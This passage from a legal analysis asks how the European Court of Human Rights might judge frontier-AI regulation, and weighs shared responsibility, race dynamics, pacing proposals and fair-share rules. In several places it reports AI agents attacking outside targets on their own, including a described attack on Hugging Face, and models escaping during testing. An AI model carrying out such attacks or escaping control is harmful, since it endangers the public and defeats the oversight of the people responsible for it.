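| Does it name the catastrophic harm? | Yes: the Code lists weapons and loss of control | No: the cyber bill concerns incidents at essential services | No: the plans centre on fundamental rights | Yes: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | Yes: it largely follows California |
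| Does it set a level of protection? | No: each company defines its own tiers | No: MPs list this as the first gap | No: there is no draft law | No: companies write their own thresholds | No: the ban on unreasonable risk was dropped |
| Are there dated steps? | Partly: duties have start dates, but there are no safety milestones | No: the details await later regulations | No: the only date is for a consultation | Partly: there are regular reviews, but no milestones | Partly: there is a start date, but no milestones |
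| Is there independent proof? | Partly: the AI Office can test, and outside evaluation has exceptions | Partly: AISI tests with developers' consent | No: there is no duty to test | No: audits are optional | Partly: a state office oversees, but there is no audit duty |
| Is there updating? | Partly: frameworks change yearly, with no official target to update | Partly: ministers could amend regulations | No: there is nothing to update | Partly: companies review their frameworks yearly | Partly: companies review their frameworks, and the office reports yearly |
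| Are there sanctions? | Yes: fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover and withdrawal of models | Only proposed, for suppliers to essential services | No: there are no rules to enforce | Weak: $1 million per violation | Weak: $1 million, then $3 million |
| Is there adaptation? | Partly: separate cyber laws cover essential services | Partly: officials find and fix flaws in public systems | Partly: general cyber and epidemic rules apply | Little: incident reports go to emergency officials | Little: the law covers incident reports |

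The second row has the same answer throughout because every government that has legislated on frontier AI lets companies decide what level of risk is acceptable, at least in the first instance.

### Whether ordinary law is already enough

A government could object that the comparison covers only laws with "AI" in the title. The Court has never required a single statute for each danger. In *Hardy and Maile*, which concerned gas terminals in a Welsh harbour, several British authorities shared responsibility under separate planning, hazardous substances and shipping laws, and the Court was satisfied with the system as a whole.

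Britain already has a good deal of relevant law. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to develop or produce biological weapons, and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids hacking. The government's best argument may be the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to run their businesses, so far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing other people to risks to their health or safety. The courts have held that prosecutors must prove only that there was a risk, not that anyone was hurt. On its face, this duty could apply to an AI laboratory in London.

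Product law is expanding too. A revised EU product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October that software and AI should count as products however companies supply them, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Since September, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to give a first warning within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a digital product or a severe incident occurs.

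Each of these laws leaves out part of the problem:

- Criminal law punishes people who intend harm. Nobody has to have ordered an attack that AI agents begin on their own during a test, so there may be nobody to convict.
- Product liability pays only after the harm, which is too late for a catastrophe.
- The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act generally does not extend to standalone cloud services, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. Many people use frontier models in exactly that form.
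- The health and safety duty has never, as far as is publicly known, served to regulate the training of a frontier model. An inspector would have to decide what is "reasonably practicable" without any agreed safety standard.

The Court also expects rules that suit the activity being regulated. The government could credibly argue that the health and safety duty meets this requirement for frontier models if the regulator had published guidance for AI laboratories, hired specialists and carried out inspections. Without these steps, the government would be relying on a law it had not tried to use. Its spokesperson's admission that existing law may not always be enough would also count against it.

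Ordinary law is a better defence for a state without a frontier developer, because it can cover most of the adaptation the state owes. The state would still have to show that officials had asked whether AI changes the threat and had updated the rules where it does.

### An overall judgment

Paragraph 551 of *KlimaSeniorinnen* requires judging each record as a whole rather than counting the empty cells. The result depends on whether the Court applies the ordinary duty to regulate dangerous activities or a standard closer to the one it set for climate change, and it has not said which it would use for AI.

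The EU's framework would probably satisfy the ordinary duty. It has binding duties, a regulator with specialist staff, a power to withdraw models, and fines that would matter to the largest companies. The Court gives states a wide margin and does not expect every measure to work perfectly in its first months. A claimant's best argument would be that the AI Office rarely checks what companies declare, and that argument would grow stronger each year this remained true.

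Under a standard modelled on the climate judgment, the main weakness of EU law would be that it sets no level of protection. The EU has something like interim steps, updating and sanctions, but they all depend on thresholds that the regulated companies write. If a company sets its tiers too high, it can be tested, reviewed and found to comply while exposing people to a great deal of risk. The Court could treat this as one shortcoming among several strengths, or decide that it undermines those strengths. Minimum tiers in the Code for each of the four dangers would remove most of the doubt, especially if the Commission used its power under Article 56 to make the Code generally valid across the EU.

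The United Kingdom is the most exposed of the three. It has a frontier developer on its territory, and its prime minister has described the danger in stronger terms than most governments use, but nobody in Britain can require a developer to hand over a model or stop a release because of a catastrophic risk. As in the Swiss climate case, the omissions reinforce one another, because without access the government has no reliable proof and so cannot know whether its policy needs to change. This record would be hard to defend even under a wide margin of appreciation. The government could point to AISI, the repairs to public systems and the amendment to the cyber bill, but these measures would carry much more weight if the regulations under the new clause covered models before release.

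The government's other defence would be that regulation delays or prevents model releases. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the United Kingdom, compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Slower access to models that find software flaws could make people less safe. But the UK had no frontier AI statute when these delays occurred, so such a statute cannot be the cause of every delay. Delays are a good reason to design approvals that take only weeks, but a weak reason to have none.

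Switzerland has the fewest entries in the checklist but also a lighter duty. Its current shortcomings concern adaptation, which general law partly covers, so a finding against it would be unlikely on present facts. The risk would increase if the 2027 consultation produced a law that did not address extreme risks after the government had asked other countries to adopt standards for them.

If the Convention bound California or New York, their laws would do well on naming the harm and requiring companies to disclose it, but badly on stopping it, because the laws would not let the state block a dangerous model it had learned about.

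### When the rules come from EU law

A resident of France or Germany would face an additional obstacle. They would have to sue the member state rather than the EU, and the state could reply that it was only following EU law. The Court assesses that defence under the presumption of equivalent protection, also called the *Bosphorus* presumption.

The rule takes its name from *Bosphorus Hava Yolları Turizm ve Ticaret Anonim Şirketi v. Ireland* (2005). Ireland had seized an aircraft that a Turkish airline had leased from the Yugoslav national carrier, because an EU regulation implementing United Nations sanctions required it. The Grand Chamber held that states remain responsible under the Convention when they transfer powers to an international organisation. But if the organisation protects fundamental rights at least as well as the Convention system does, the Court presumes that a state complies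 with the Convention when it merely carries out its obligations as a member. The Court found that EU law met this condition. A claimant can rebut the presumption by showing that protection in the particular case was "manifestly deficient".

In *Avotiņš v. Latvia* (2016) the Court stated two conditions for the presumption. EU law must have left the state no discretion, and the EU's own system of judicial supervision must have had the chance to work. The second condition usually concerns whether a national court should have referred a question to the EU's Court of Justice. In *Michaud v. France* (2012), which concerned lawyers' duty to report suspected money laundering, the presumption did not apply because the directive left France some discretion and the French court had refused to refer a question.

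Suppose a French resident complains that France lets the Paris-based developer Mistral choose its own risk thresholds. France would answer that the AI Act prevents it from imposing stricter rules. The Act's first recital supports this, stating that the regulation prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it expressly authorises them to do so. If that is right, France has no room for manoeuvre and the first condition is met.

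The claimant could reply that *Bosphorus* concerned something Ireland did because EU law required it, whereas France would be using EU law to explain a failure to act. The Court would have to decide whether the presumption extends that far. The recital also refers to AI systems, while the duties at issue concern models, so its reach is open to dispute. Article 2 of the Act leaves the member states' powers over national security intact. A government that warns its people of a threat to national security from AI could hardly claim that EU law forbids it to respond, although the EU's Court of Justice reads the national security exception narrowly.

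For many other measures, the presumption would not help France, because the AI Act does not stop a member state from preparing hospitals, controlling the sale of synthetic DNA, protecting government networks or planning for an emergency. A state is also responsible for how it performs the tasks the Act gives its national authorities. Germany, for example, has made its Federal Network Agency the central supervisor for the Act, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Germany would be responsible if the agency lacked the staff to do its work, because EU law does not require understaffing.

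Failures by the Commission itself are harder to challenge in Strasbourg. In *Connolly v. 15 Member States* (2008), a dismissed Commission official complained about the EU courts' handling of his case, and the Strasbourg court declared the complaint inadmissible because no member state had taken part in the events. By the same logic, a resident could not sue France over the AI Office's failure to evaluate an American model. The claimant would have to argue that the system to which France had transferred its powers was itself deficient, an argument the Court recognised as possible in *Gasparini v. Italy and Belgium* (2009), a dispute about NATO staff pensions.

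That argument has one strong point, which is that individuals can rarely challenge EU legislation directly. In *Carvalho* (2021), the Court of Justice dismissed a case brought by families who considered the EU's climate targets too weak, because the targets did not affect them individually in the way the EU treaties require. Someone who considered the AI Act too weak would face the same barrier and have to persuade a national court to refer the question to the Court of Justice. If the national court refused without good reason, the second condition for the presumption might fail, and Strasbourg could review the case in the ordinary way. A claimant should therefore ask for a reference at every stage in the national courts, even if the request is unlikely to succeed.

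## The drop-in-the-ocean argument and the AI race

A government whose AI laws fell short of the checklist could still argue that better laws would achieve nothing, because most frontier developers work in the United States and China. Switzerland made a similar argument about greenhouse gases, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled separately on who is responsible when many states contribute to a harm and on what a claimant must prove about cause and effect. The distinction matters for the race argument, which holds that restraint is pointless while foreign rivals carry on. Most of that argument repeats the Swiss defence, but one part is new and the Court has never addressed it.

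### Each state answers for its own share

Switzerland questioned how far a country with a small share of global emissions could be held responsible for a problem that all states must act on. In paragraphs 441 to 443, the European Court of Human Rights agreed that states should tackle climate change together. But the climate treaties rest on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country must act according to its means. The Court concluded that what a state must do depends on its own capabilities, whatever other states do or fail to do. A state should not "evade its responsibility by pointing to the responsibility of other States", including states outside the Convention.

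The Court gave two further reasons that do not depend on the climate treaties. First, it has already held several states responsible for parts of the same wrong. In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), Belgium sent an Afghan asylum seeker back to Greece, where the authorities detained him in degrading conditions and then left him to live on the street. Greece was responsible for the conditions and Belgium for exposing him to them. Second, under general international law, each state is judged on its own conduct and obligations.

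These reasons are the useful ones for AI, because no AI treaty says that states share responsibility according to their means. A claimant could cite them against a European government that blamed American or Chinese companies. But they only stop a state from escaping a duty it already has, so the claimant would first have to show that the state must regulate, for instance under the ordinary rules on dangerous activities. They also do not settle how much each state must do.

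### A real prospect of reducing the harm

In paragraph 444, the Court applies its real-prospect test to the drop-in-the-ocean argument, the defence that one state's contribution is too small for its action to make a difference. Under this test, it is enough that the authorities neglected reasonable steps that might have offered "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". A claimant does not have to prove that the harm would not have happened if the state had acted.

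The Court took the test from cases such as *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014). In 1973 a teacher sexually abused a girl at an Irish primary school that the state funded and the Catholic Church managed. A parent had complained about him earlier, but the priest in charge did not tell the state, which had no system of its own for receiving such complaints. Nobody could prove that a proper system would have stopped the teacher. The Court held Ireland responsible because such a system could reasonably have been expected to prevent the abuse or at least reduce the risk.

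The test works differently for climate change. A complaints system had some chance of preventing all the harm to one girl, whereas a cut in emissions is almost certain to prevent a tiny part of the harm to everyone. The IPCC's central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Emitting the larger of the two carbon budgets that the applicant association calculated for Switzerland, 0.44 billion tonnes, would therefore cause about 0.0002°C of warming. The Court did not make this calculation, but its reasoning evidently does not require a state's effort to make a measurable difference.

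Regulation of AI resembles the Irish case more than the Swiss one. A safety rule for a single laboratory would probably change nothing, because that laboratory would probably not have caused a catastrophe without it, but the rule has a small chance of preventing enormous harm. A claimant would have to persuade the Court that a chance of perhaps one in several thousand is "real". The severity of the harm should help, since the Court expects more of a state when the impact is graver.

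The test also requires the missing measure to be reasonable and to offer a prospect of less harm, a limit that neither Ireland nor Switzerland could use. In paragraph 439 the Court described the essence of the climate duty as reducing the risk of harm to individuals. At worst, a complaints system would have done nothing for the girl in the Irish case. The Court has not said how to treat a measure that might help but might also make the danger worse.

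### The International Court of Justice on many contributors

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the General Assembly. Unlike a judgment, the opinion is not binding, but it interprets customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, so it is relevant to countries outside the European Convention.

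The judges rejected some governments' argument that one state cannot be held responsible for damage that many have caused together. They held that an injured state can bring a claim against any state that has broken its obligations, without involving the others. Even when private companies produced the emissions, a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them.

The opinion separates breach of duty from causation of damage, which the European Court's test brings together. A state breaches its duty if it does not take the measures in its power to prevent significant harm, even if nobody proves damage. Someone who claims reparation must also prove causation. The judges rejected the arguments that causation is impossible to prove for climate change and that courts should presume it. They require "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage,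 which a court must examine case by case.

A claimant in an AI case who wanted better regulation, not money, could use this distinction. The comparison is weaker on attribution. The judges noted that scientists can work out each state's total contribution to global emissions, but nobody can do the same for AI risk. Another weakness is that the customary duty in the opinion concerns the environment. A pathogen or a hostile computer system that crossed borders might fall under the wider principle that a state must not let its territory be used to harm others, but no international court has applied that principle to AI.

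The most useful passages for AI concern cooperation. States have some discretion over how they limit their emissions, but under paragraph 306 they may not use it as an excuse for failing to cooperate, or present their efforts as purely voluntary. They do not have to conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts towards collective action. If a state plans an activity that could cause significant harm elsewhere, it may also have to notify and consult the countries at risk. If a government says the AI race prevents it from safely acting alone, the problem calls for cooperation, and the government should be able to show what it has done to bring that about.

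### Calls to slow down and the replies

The race argument became a public dispute between companies and governments in 2026. An open letter on pacing AI development came out at the end of July, according to *ModelTalk*, a podcast from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up.

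He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. Second, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

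In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast development proceeds, which is different from pausing it. Leicht complains that nobody yet knows how to implement pacing. OpenAI head Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

President Trump disagreed. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes him as saying that the United States led China and should keep its lead "because whoever wins AI wins". The same report describes an editorial in the Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times that called the essay an attempt to hold back China. Amodei did ask for tighter controls on chip exports to China as well as slower development.

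After a summit in September, the White House nevertheless announced a channel through which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments had also agreed to hold further discussions.

Anthropic then voluntarily slowed down somewhat. On 30 November it disclosed that it had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January to better protect the model's weights and bring its behaviour closer to what the company intends. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company is testing a rule under which it will not use a new frontier model to improve the next generation for the first 14 days after training.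 Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Both sides of a court case could quote Amodei. A claimant would point out that the head of a leading developer considers a compulsory waiting period reasonable, which makes it harder for a government to argue that every restraint is unreasonable. The government would quote *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. It could add that, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic describes its own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

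The race argument contains four different claims, and the Court's reasoning affects each of them differently.

### The claim that domestic developers are a small part of the total

Some governments might argue that regulating their country's one laboratory would barely change the world's risk because there are many others. Switzerland made a similar argument about climate change, and the Court's two reasons for rejecting it also apply to AI. A state is responsible for the laboratory on its territory, and its action counts even if it does not remove the whole danger.

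The drop-in-the-ocean argument is weaker for AI than it was for emissions. A country that produces a thousandth of the world's carbon dioxide causes about a thousandth of the warming, but a company that accounts for a thousandth of the probability of an AI catastrophe would cause all of the harm if the catastrophe happened there. According to Diario TI, Amodei similarly argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company that does not comply could endanger the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all came from a single developer.

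A state with no frontier AI developers to restrain can make the drop-in-the-ocean argument more credibly. But its duties would mainly concern adaptation, which does not depend on the size of its AI industry.

### The claim that development would move abroad

A company might avoid a new safety law by training its models in another country and selling them back to the first. Climate policy has the same problem, known as carbon leakage, in which a cement works closes and the country imports cement from a plant with weaker rules. The Court's point about each state's own share does not settle this, because the government is predicting that its own measure would have little effect, not blaming other states. A court therefore has to assess that prediction under the real-prospect test.

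For the defence to succeed, nearly all of the regulated activity would have to move abroad. If half of it moved and remained as dangerous as before, the law would still reduce the risk from the half that stayed. If the activity became more dangerous after moving, less displacement would be enough to cancel the benefit. A government would therefore need evidence of how many companies would leave and what rules they would face elsewhere. A developer's threat to leave would be weak evidence, because every regulated company has a reason to make it.

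Rules can also apply to the sale of a model rather than its training. The EU AI Act covers companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they trained them, so a company that moves abroad keeps its duties unless it gives up European customers. Such rules work less well against dangers that arise before release. A model that escaped from a foreign data centre during testing could harm people in a country where it had never been sold. A claimant demanding rules on training would therefore need a stronger answer to the displacement argument than one demanding rules on sale.

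### The claim that careless developers would take the lead

The most serious version of the race argument is that restraint could increase the danger. If a careful company slows down and a careless one overtakes it, the world's most powerful system would belong to the company less able to control it.

AI differs from climate change here. Apart from displacement, a tonne of carbon dioxide that a country does not emit always helps, because it cannot cause another country to emit more. In an AI race, restraint can change how rivals behave even if no company moves and no customer switches. A competitor might see a chance to take the lead and shorten its testing.

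A small increase in a careless developer's risk could cancel the benefit of regulating a careful one. Suppose that the careful developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the careless one has a 1 per cent chance, for a combined risk of about 1.1 per cent. A new law halves the careful developer's risk, which removes 0.05 percentage points. If the careless developer's risk rises by a twentieth in response, to 1.05 per cent, the law has no net benefit. If it rises by a tenth, to 1.1 per cent, the combined risk increases to about 1.15 per cent.

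A slowdown in the United States could also slow Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) estimates that they are six to seven months behind American developers, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from American models partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They also copy efficient methods that others have already tested. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' fewer models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Restricting computing power or the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

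If that is right, restraint by the leader also slows its followers, which a cut in emissions does not do. But the estimates come from one analysis of two countries, and the article notes caveats. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reaches the more common conclusion that a slowdown by one side alone does not work, so it examines ways for the two sides to check on each other.

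People who want much stronger measures than Amodei also disagree with him about rivals. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China will probably be necessary, and he sees the race as a reason to seek one rather than to keep going. He would pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible.

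Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe, whereas evenly matched rivals would have no good options. ChinaTalk later estimated that the United States has a lead of only slightly more than six months. Using all six months for safety work would be reckless if China kept its pace, but could be acceptable if China depended on American models for much of its progress.

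A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute tries to identify when each of these stories holds. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column, summarises the model. Two rivals decide whether to pause or race, and the outcome depends on:

- the gap between them
- how much the winner gains
- how much a loss of control would cost
- how sure they are that there is a prize to win

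Depending on these values, both pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the one behind sprints to catch up. In another case, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. The column reports that the one behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when it has fewer chips.

The race argument is strongest where the leader would pause and the follower would speed up. Where both want to pause but do not trust each other, they need a way to check that the other has paused, and a state can work on that without slowing anyone down. Few European governments are among the two main rivals. The United Kingdom has the best claim to be involved, through Google DeepMind.

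A government could legitimately argue in Strasbourg that a particular restraint would backfire. The Court did not reject that argument in the Swiss case, because nobody could seriously claim that cutting Swiss emissions would warm the planet. The argument concerns whether a measure works, so the judges would examine it under the real-prospect test and give the state a wide margin to choose a different measure.

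However, this argument applies only to measures that slow a developer safer than the rivals who would gain. The government must also explain which rival would benefit and how. Otherwise, any state could use the same argument to justify having no rules, and all of them would be racing because of each other. Even a government that proved its case against a pause would have to protect people by other means.

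### The claim that national security requires speed

A government might accept that fast development is risky but think it worse to let an adversary gain a decisive military advantage. In a 2026 paper on AI leadership, Anthropic argued that democracies could build a commanding lead by 2028 and so avoid an unstable race between near-equals. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express.

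Article 8 of the European Convention lists national security among the grounds on which a state may limit the right to private life, and the Court usually gives governments considerable room to judge threats. But it does not accept a bare claim of national security as sufficient proof, and it looks for safeguards against abuse. The Court's first answer gives the claimant little help, because the government does not deny its share of responsibility but argues that it has to protect people from two dangers at once.

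The judges could ask whether the government had compared those dangers. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than shown. He asks which capabilities a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination. He also asks why a government should expect to keep control of an AI so powerful that it outweighs industry, energy and alliances.

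National security is also a reason for some safety rules. If spies can steal a model's weights, faster development gives the adversary a better model sooner. Agents that attack outside targets on their own are a poor military asset. A government relying on national security would therefore struggle to defend a lack of protection against theft. It could also often exempt defence users from a waiting period without exempting the company from every other rule.

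For most Council of Europe members, the claim that their speed in developing AI will decide the balance of power also has little basis in fact. A country whose only developer is a year behind the leaders cannot credibly make it. A more modest and plausible reason for such a country to protect a domestic company would be to avoid depending on foreign models for its own defence.

### A state with one mid-sized developer

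Suppose a European state has 10 million residents and one AI developer, which is about a year behind the leaders. All the numbers here are invented. The yearly risk of an AI catastrophe worldwide is 1 per cent, or 100 in 10,000, and the domestic developer accounts for 4 of those 100. A catastrophe would kill one in ten of the state's residents. The government is considering a law that would require independent testing, protection of model weights and a 60-day wait before the developer uses a new model to build its successor. Experts expect the law to halve the risk from the developer.

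| Outcome | Domestic developer | All others | Total (in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Law, and the developer stays | 2 | 96 | 98 |
| Law, and the developer moves to a country without rules | 6 | 96 | 102 |
| Law, and others' risk rises by 1 per cent | 2 | 97 | 99 |
| Law, and others' risk rises by 3 per cent | 2 | 98.9 | 100.9 |

If the developer stays and nobody else reacts, the total yearly probability of a catastrophe falls by only 2 per cent. But a catastrophe would kill a million residents, so reducing its probability by 2 in 10,000 prevents 200 deaths a year on average. Few people would dismiss a road safety law that prevented that many deaths as a drop in the ocean.

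The developer might leave, and the table assumes that its risk would then rise to 6 because nobody would supervise it. If there is a one in five chance that it leaves, its expected risk under the law is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6, or 2.8, which is still below the 4 expected without the law. The law does more harm than good only if the chance of leaving is above one half. If the waiting period would drive the developer away, the government could drop it and keep the testing and security rules.

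The others' risk would have to rise by about 2 per cent to cancel the benefit, and it is hard to see how a 60-day delay at a company a year behind the leaders would cause that rise. No rival would take the lead because of the delay, since the company was not leading. The company might lose some customers and researchers to less careful competitors, and the government should examine that.

The calculation would be different for a state whose developer leads the world and is already much safer than its rivals. If that company accounted for 5 of the 100, halving its risk would remove 2.5, while slowing it might change the behaviour of every company behind it. The race argument deserves the most attention in this case, and it would have to rest on real estimates. A court could not check invented figures like these, but it could ask whether the government had tried to make the comparison.

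### Measures that survive every version of the argument

Some measures reduce risk without giving a careless rival an advantage, so a government cannot use the race argument to avoid them:

- **Protecting model weights.** Theft is a quick way for a careless rival to catch up. Security takes staff and money, and may cost a few weeks, but it protects a lead as well as the public.
- **Reporting incidents.** A company can tell the authorities about an escape or a break-in without slowing its research much, and other companies can learn from the report.
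- **Inspection during development.** Evaluators who work inside a company can check its practices while it continues to train. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, which is a reason for a legal right of entry.
- **Equal rules for models sold in the country.** Domestic and foreign developers bear the same burden, so the law does not favour the less careful one.
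- **Adaptation.** No rival gains from a country's working backups or vaccine stocks.
- **Conditional restraint.** Parliament could pass a waiting period that takes effect when named countries adopt an equivalent rule. It would impose no unilateral delay, and the rule would be ready if an agreement came.
- **Work towards an agreement.** Diplomacy costs little and addresses the reason for the race.

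The real-prospect test is easy to apply to most of these measures. A state with no rule against stealing model weights could hardly argue that such a rule would have had no chance of reducing harm. Mowshowitz, who thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, believes the United States has room to take reasonable precautions in any case.

A state's work towards an agreement is harder to judge because one state cannot make others sign. Verification is the main obstacle. The New Indian Express reports that the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering ordinary questions. European states could fund research into ways of telling these uses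 apart, or offer their own data centres for trial inspections. They could also share incident reports with China as well as with allies, since the KU Leuven model suggests that a rival becomes more cautious when it sees how harmful a loss of control would be.

A government's diplomatic record would also be evidence of whether it believed its own defence. If it told the Court that restraint is useless without China, the judges could ask what it had proposed to China, whether it had supported common rules at international summits, and whether it had offered to accept inspections. A government that had refused to negotiate would have helped cause the lack of an agreement that it was using as an excuse.

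## Dividing the duty among states

If each state is responsible for its own share of a common effort regardless of what its rivals do, a court needs some idea of how large that share is. Governments have argued about how to set these shares for greenhouse gases since they signed the first climate treaty in 1992, and researchers have turned the main positions into formulas, but the argument has hardly begun for AI.

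### What the Court said about shares

In paragraph 442 of KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights based each state's share on the climate treaties' principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Under that principle, a rich country that has emitted a lot should do more than a poor one that has emitted little. In paragraph 571 the Court added that states must act "on the basis of equity".

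The Court gave no formula for converting these terms into tonnes of emissions. It did not say how to weigh wealth against past emissions, or from which year to count those emissions. The Paris Agreement does not settle these questions either. It obliges states to consider fairness but lets each decide its own fair share, as Swissinfo's *Swiss climate verdict* explains.

The Court approved the German Federal Constitutional Court's view in *Neubauer* (2021) that a country can determine its carbon budget. The German judges worked with an estimate that the government's environmental advisers had based on Germany's share of the world's population, but considered it too uncertain to bind the legislature. Buser argues in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties and Intergenerational Equity* that the judges could have overcome this uncertainty by combining a per-person calculation with a climate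 goal strict enough to prevent tipping points, beyond which damage to the climate becomes self-reinforcing. The Strasbourg court therefore relied on a court that had not settled how to calculate a country's share.

Lawyers disagree about how much this requires. The law journal article *Multilayered Non-Majoritarianism* describes a procedural duty to calculate a national budget, with the result judged against principles of fairness. Greenpeace International and Climate Litigation Network's *Communication in accordance with Rule 9.2* (2025), a submission to the Committee of Ministers, goes further and argues that Switzerland must use a stricter rule than equal shares per person. But paragraph 550 does not contain the words "fair share" and calls only for a figure in line with national or global climate goals. The stricter reading depends on inferences from paragraphs 442 and 571.

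### The climate rules and the Swiss results

*Estimates of fair share carbon budgets for Switzerland* (Pelz, Robiou du Pont and Nicholls, 2025), written at the request of the applicant association and Greenpeace, uses four rules to divide among states the global carbon budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. It follows the method of the EU's scientific advisory board on climate change, with that method's most generous settings.

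| Rule | How it works | Switzerland's CO2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equal share per person, counted from 2015 | 0.26 billion tonnes left at the start of 2023 |
| Responsibility | Equal share per person, counted from 1990 | 0.09 billion tonnes left at the start of 2023 |
| Capability | Share adjusted for income per person, counted from 2015 | Used up by 2020 |
| Responsibility and capability | Share adjusted for income per person, counted from 1990 | Used up by 1999 |

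Counting from an earlier year means dividing the larger budget that remained then and deducting from each country's share what it has emitted since. Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz explains why this matters with the example of five friends sharing a pizza. If one eats a fifth at once and all five then split the rest equally, that friend gets 36 per cent and the others get 16 per cent each.

A rule based on ability to pay leaves a rich country with a smaller carbon budget. Switzerland had 0.11 per cent of the world's population in 2017 but 0.46 per cent of its economic output, according to ISIpedia's *Short introduction on Switzerland's emissions*, so its output per person was about four times the world average.

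The starting year also affects how far Switzerland's planned emissions appear to exceed an equal share. The government expects Switzerland to emit 660 million tonnes between 2020 and 2050, or 0.13 per cent of the global budget, according to Swissinfo. That is about a fifth more than Switzerland's share of the world's population. Greenpeace International and Climate Litigation Network put the figure at 0.33 per cent, three times the population share. That would be right only if the global budget were 200 billion tonnes, but the government's percentage implies about 500 billion. Pelz and colleagues count from 2015 and use a more recent global budget. On their figures, Switzerland plans to emit 530 million tonnes from 2023, about twice its equal share.

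The results for the EU as a whole vary even more. Its advisory board found that the EU's fair share of greenhouse gas emissions for 2020 to 2050 could be anything from 40 billion tonnes to minus 85 billion, where a negative figure means the EU has already used more than its share. The most ambitious domestic path the board considered would emit 52 billion tonnes. The board recommended cutting emissions as far as feasible at home and supporting cuts elsewhere to make up the shortfall, without choosing between the rules. It excluded only "grandfathering", which gives larger shares to countries that already emit more, because it did not consider this a standard of equity.

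### What the rules could mean for AI

An equal share per person makes sense for emissions because everyone needs food, heating and transport, and providing them still releases carbon. Nobody needs a share of catastrophic risk, so it would be strange to let Indian companies endanger the world more than British ones just because India has more people. Population is more useful for dividing costs, for example if states set up a joint testing institute.

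A rule based on past contribution would place most of the burden on the United States, where most of the leading AI companies grew. Such a rule suits AI less well than climate change, because carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 is still warming the planet, whereas a model from 2020 is far too weak to cause a catastrophe. Most of the danger comes from models that developers have yet to build. Knowledge from earlier work persists, as do any published model weights, but their contribution to the risk is hard to measure, and some of that knowledge also makes AI safer.

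Wealth and technical ability come closest to the "capabilities" in paragraph 442. If the duty were divided by these capabilities, Switzerland would owe a good deal even though it hosts no leading frontier developer, because it could train evaluators and pay for safety research. A poorer state with few specialists would owe less.

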